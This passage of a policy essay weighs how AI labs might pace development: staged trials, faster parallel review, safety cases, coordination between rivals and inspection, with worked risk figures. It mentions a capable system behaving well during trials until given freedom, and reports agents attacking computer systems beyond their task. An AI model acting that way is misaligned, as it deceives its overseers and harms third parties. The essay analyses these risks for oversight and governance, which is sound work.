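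However, trials on weaker systems leave open the hardest question, which is whether the method would work on a more capable one. Testing it on a chatbot that can't break into a data centre won't show whether it would stop a system that can. A very capable system might also understand that it was in a trial and behave well until its developer gave it more freedom. Conversations without misbehaviour would be little evidence against that possibility, however many there were. The most capable system may also work differently inside from the ones the method succeeded on, a limit Bostrom describes for all research in Phase 1.

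Limited tasks have a similar weakness. If a developer lets a powerful system design drugs but checks every result, the developer learns whether the system designs drugs honestly under supervision, but learns less about how it would behave if nobody could check. Moving from supervised to unsupervised work is therefore a new decision, not just another step in the same trial.

Staged use is best at reducing the everyday harm that continues during a review. It can also bring forward some of a powerful system's benefits, perhaps a large share if the valuable tasks are easy to supervise. If the system's main value would come from acting without supervision, most of the benefit is still delayed.

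### Checking the method faster

During part of any delay, nobody learns anything. If three groups of reviewers each need three months, the review takes nine months when they work one after another and three when they work at the same time. For the hypothetical medical system that would prevent 20,000 deaths a year, working at the same time would cut the number of preventable deaths during the review from 15,000 to 5,000.

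Working in parallel also keeps the reviewers from copying one another's conclusions. But the developer has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a sound method and a 30% chance of passing an unsound one. If all three must approve, they reject 27% of sound methods and pass 2.7% of unsound ones. If two approvals are enough, they reject only 2.8% of sound methods but pass 22% of unsound ones. Requiring unanimity makes sense for a system that could cause a catastrophe, and requiring a majority makes sense for a chatbot that the developer can retrain.

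Developers can save more time by agreeing on the criteria for accepting the method before they see the results. Otherwise, a cautious reviewer can keep asking for one more experiment, and an impatient manager can say at any point that the existing ones are enough. A deadline helps for the same reason, but the developer must also decide what happens when it passes. Accepting the method by default would let unsound methods through when reviewers run out of time, while rejecting it by default would let opponents block it by stalling. A better rule might require a decision on the available evidence and allow an extension only for a named test whose result could change that decision.

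Criteria can take the form of a safety case, a tool from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A developer can start writing one while researchers are still improving the method, and reviewers can work on different parts of it at once. Reviewers who object have to say which step fails, which should make it easier to tell whether a gap can be repaired. However, a safety case for a very capable system would still contain arguments that nobody can test.

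A developer could also require a safety case to continue training its most capable models, not only to release them. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. The drawback is that training would stop whenever the safety case wasn't ready. OpenAI was still rewriting its safety rules during its training pause in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company that settled its rules in advance could avoid some delays of this kind.

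A company that imposes such a condition on itself may fall behind those that don't, but the law could apply it to everyone. On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Bostrom thinks rules that permit deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but he doubts that governments could specify the criteria precisely enough. He also warns that badly designed rules could produce paperwork that slows useful products and crowds out real safety work without reducing the danger.

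### Getting rivals to wait too

Coordination can reduce the risk of being overtaken by a rival, which faster reviews and staged trials barely affect. In the earlier example, launching today carried a 5% risk, while waiting six months carried a 7.4% risk because a careless rival might launch first. If the rival also agreed to wait and kept its word, the risk from waiting would be 2%. Even an agreement that cut the rival's chance of going first from 30% to 10% would make waiting safer than launching today.

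The companies have trouble reaching such an agreement because each may gain by speeding up, regardless of what the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not to impose one, because companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI endorsed the idea but said only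 that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future".

The cautious wording made the statement easier to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories don't agree with one another. Their support is only weak evidence against Karnofsky's view that few leading developers care about slowing down, since signing didn't commit anyone to giving anything up.

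Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months, more powerful misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

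Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want companies to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

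Amodei's argument conflicts with Bostrom's advice to hurry now and pause later. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, safety research is already productive and an early slowdown could achieve a lot. In the 20% example, an extra year early on would have to cut the launch risk by about 45%, instead of 5%, to be worth as much as a late one. But those figures omit an advantage of Amodei's plan, which is that companies that have learned to slow down together may be more able to pause when a dangerous system exists.

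A slowdown that everybody joins delays the benefits of advanced AI for everybody. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Advanced AI would not save all of them at once, but if it would eventually prevent even a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million deaths that it could have prevented.

### What had companies done by December 2026?

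By December, the companies had mostly taken steps that each could take alone. Anthropic said in September that it was giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk, who also endorsed Amodei's call, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but would not prevent an attack by agents a company was still testing.

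The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had also pressed the companies to act together. They wrote in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he presents five elements as the minimum for an effective law. But there is little sign of a joint limit on the pace of development.

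Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and favours restricting China's access to advanced chips. Such restrictions might protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they could make China less willing to join one.

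### How would anyone know that a rival had slowed down?

A company can't safely wait unless it knows that its rival is waiting too. Embedded evaluators could help, since they would see both how a company trains its models and what it releases. They might also shorten the review of an alignment method if they had watched researchers develop it, because they would not have to start from a finished report and could judge the process as well as the result.

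Evaluators can confirm that a company follows its own rules, but this doesn't show that the rules are good enough, and thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. An agreement on the pace of AI development would also need a way to measure it. Inspectors can count released models or large training runs, but AI agents that improve algorithms may leave fewer visible traces.

Evaluators would probably not get the same access in an arrangement between countries. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI data centres were idle. He warns that some parties might cheat, or that accusations of cheating might lead to conflict. If a pause exempted national security work, development could move into military programmes, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work.

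Imperfect inspection can make waiting worthwhile. In the example with the careless rival, the company should wait if the rival's chance of launching first is below about 17%. Suppose the rival has agreed to wait but, without inspections, would have a 40% chance of secretly carrying on and launching first. If inspectors would catch and stop 70% of such attempts, the chance falls to 12%, and the company should wait. If they would stop only half, it falls to 20%, and the company should launch now despite the agreement.
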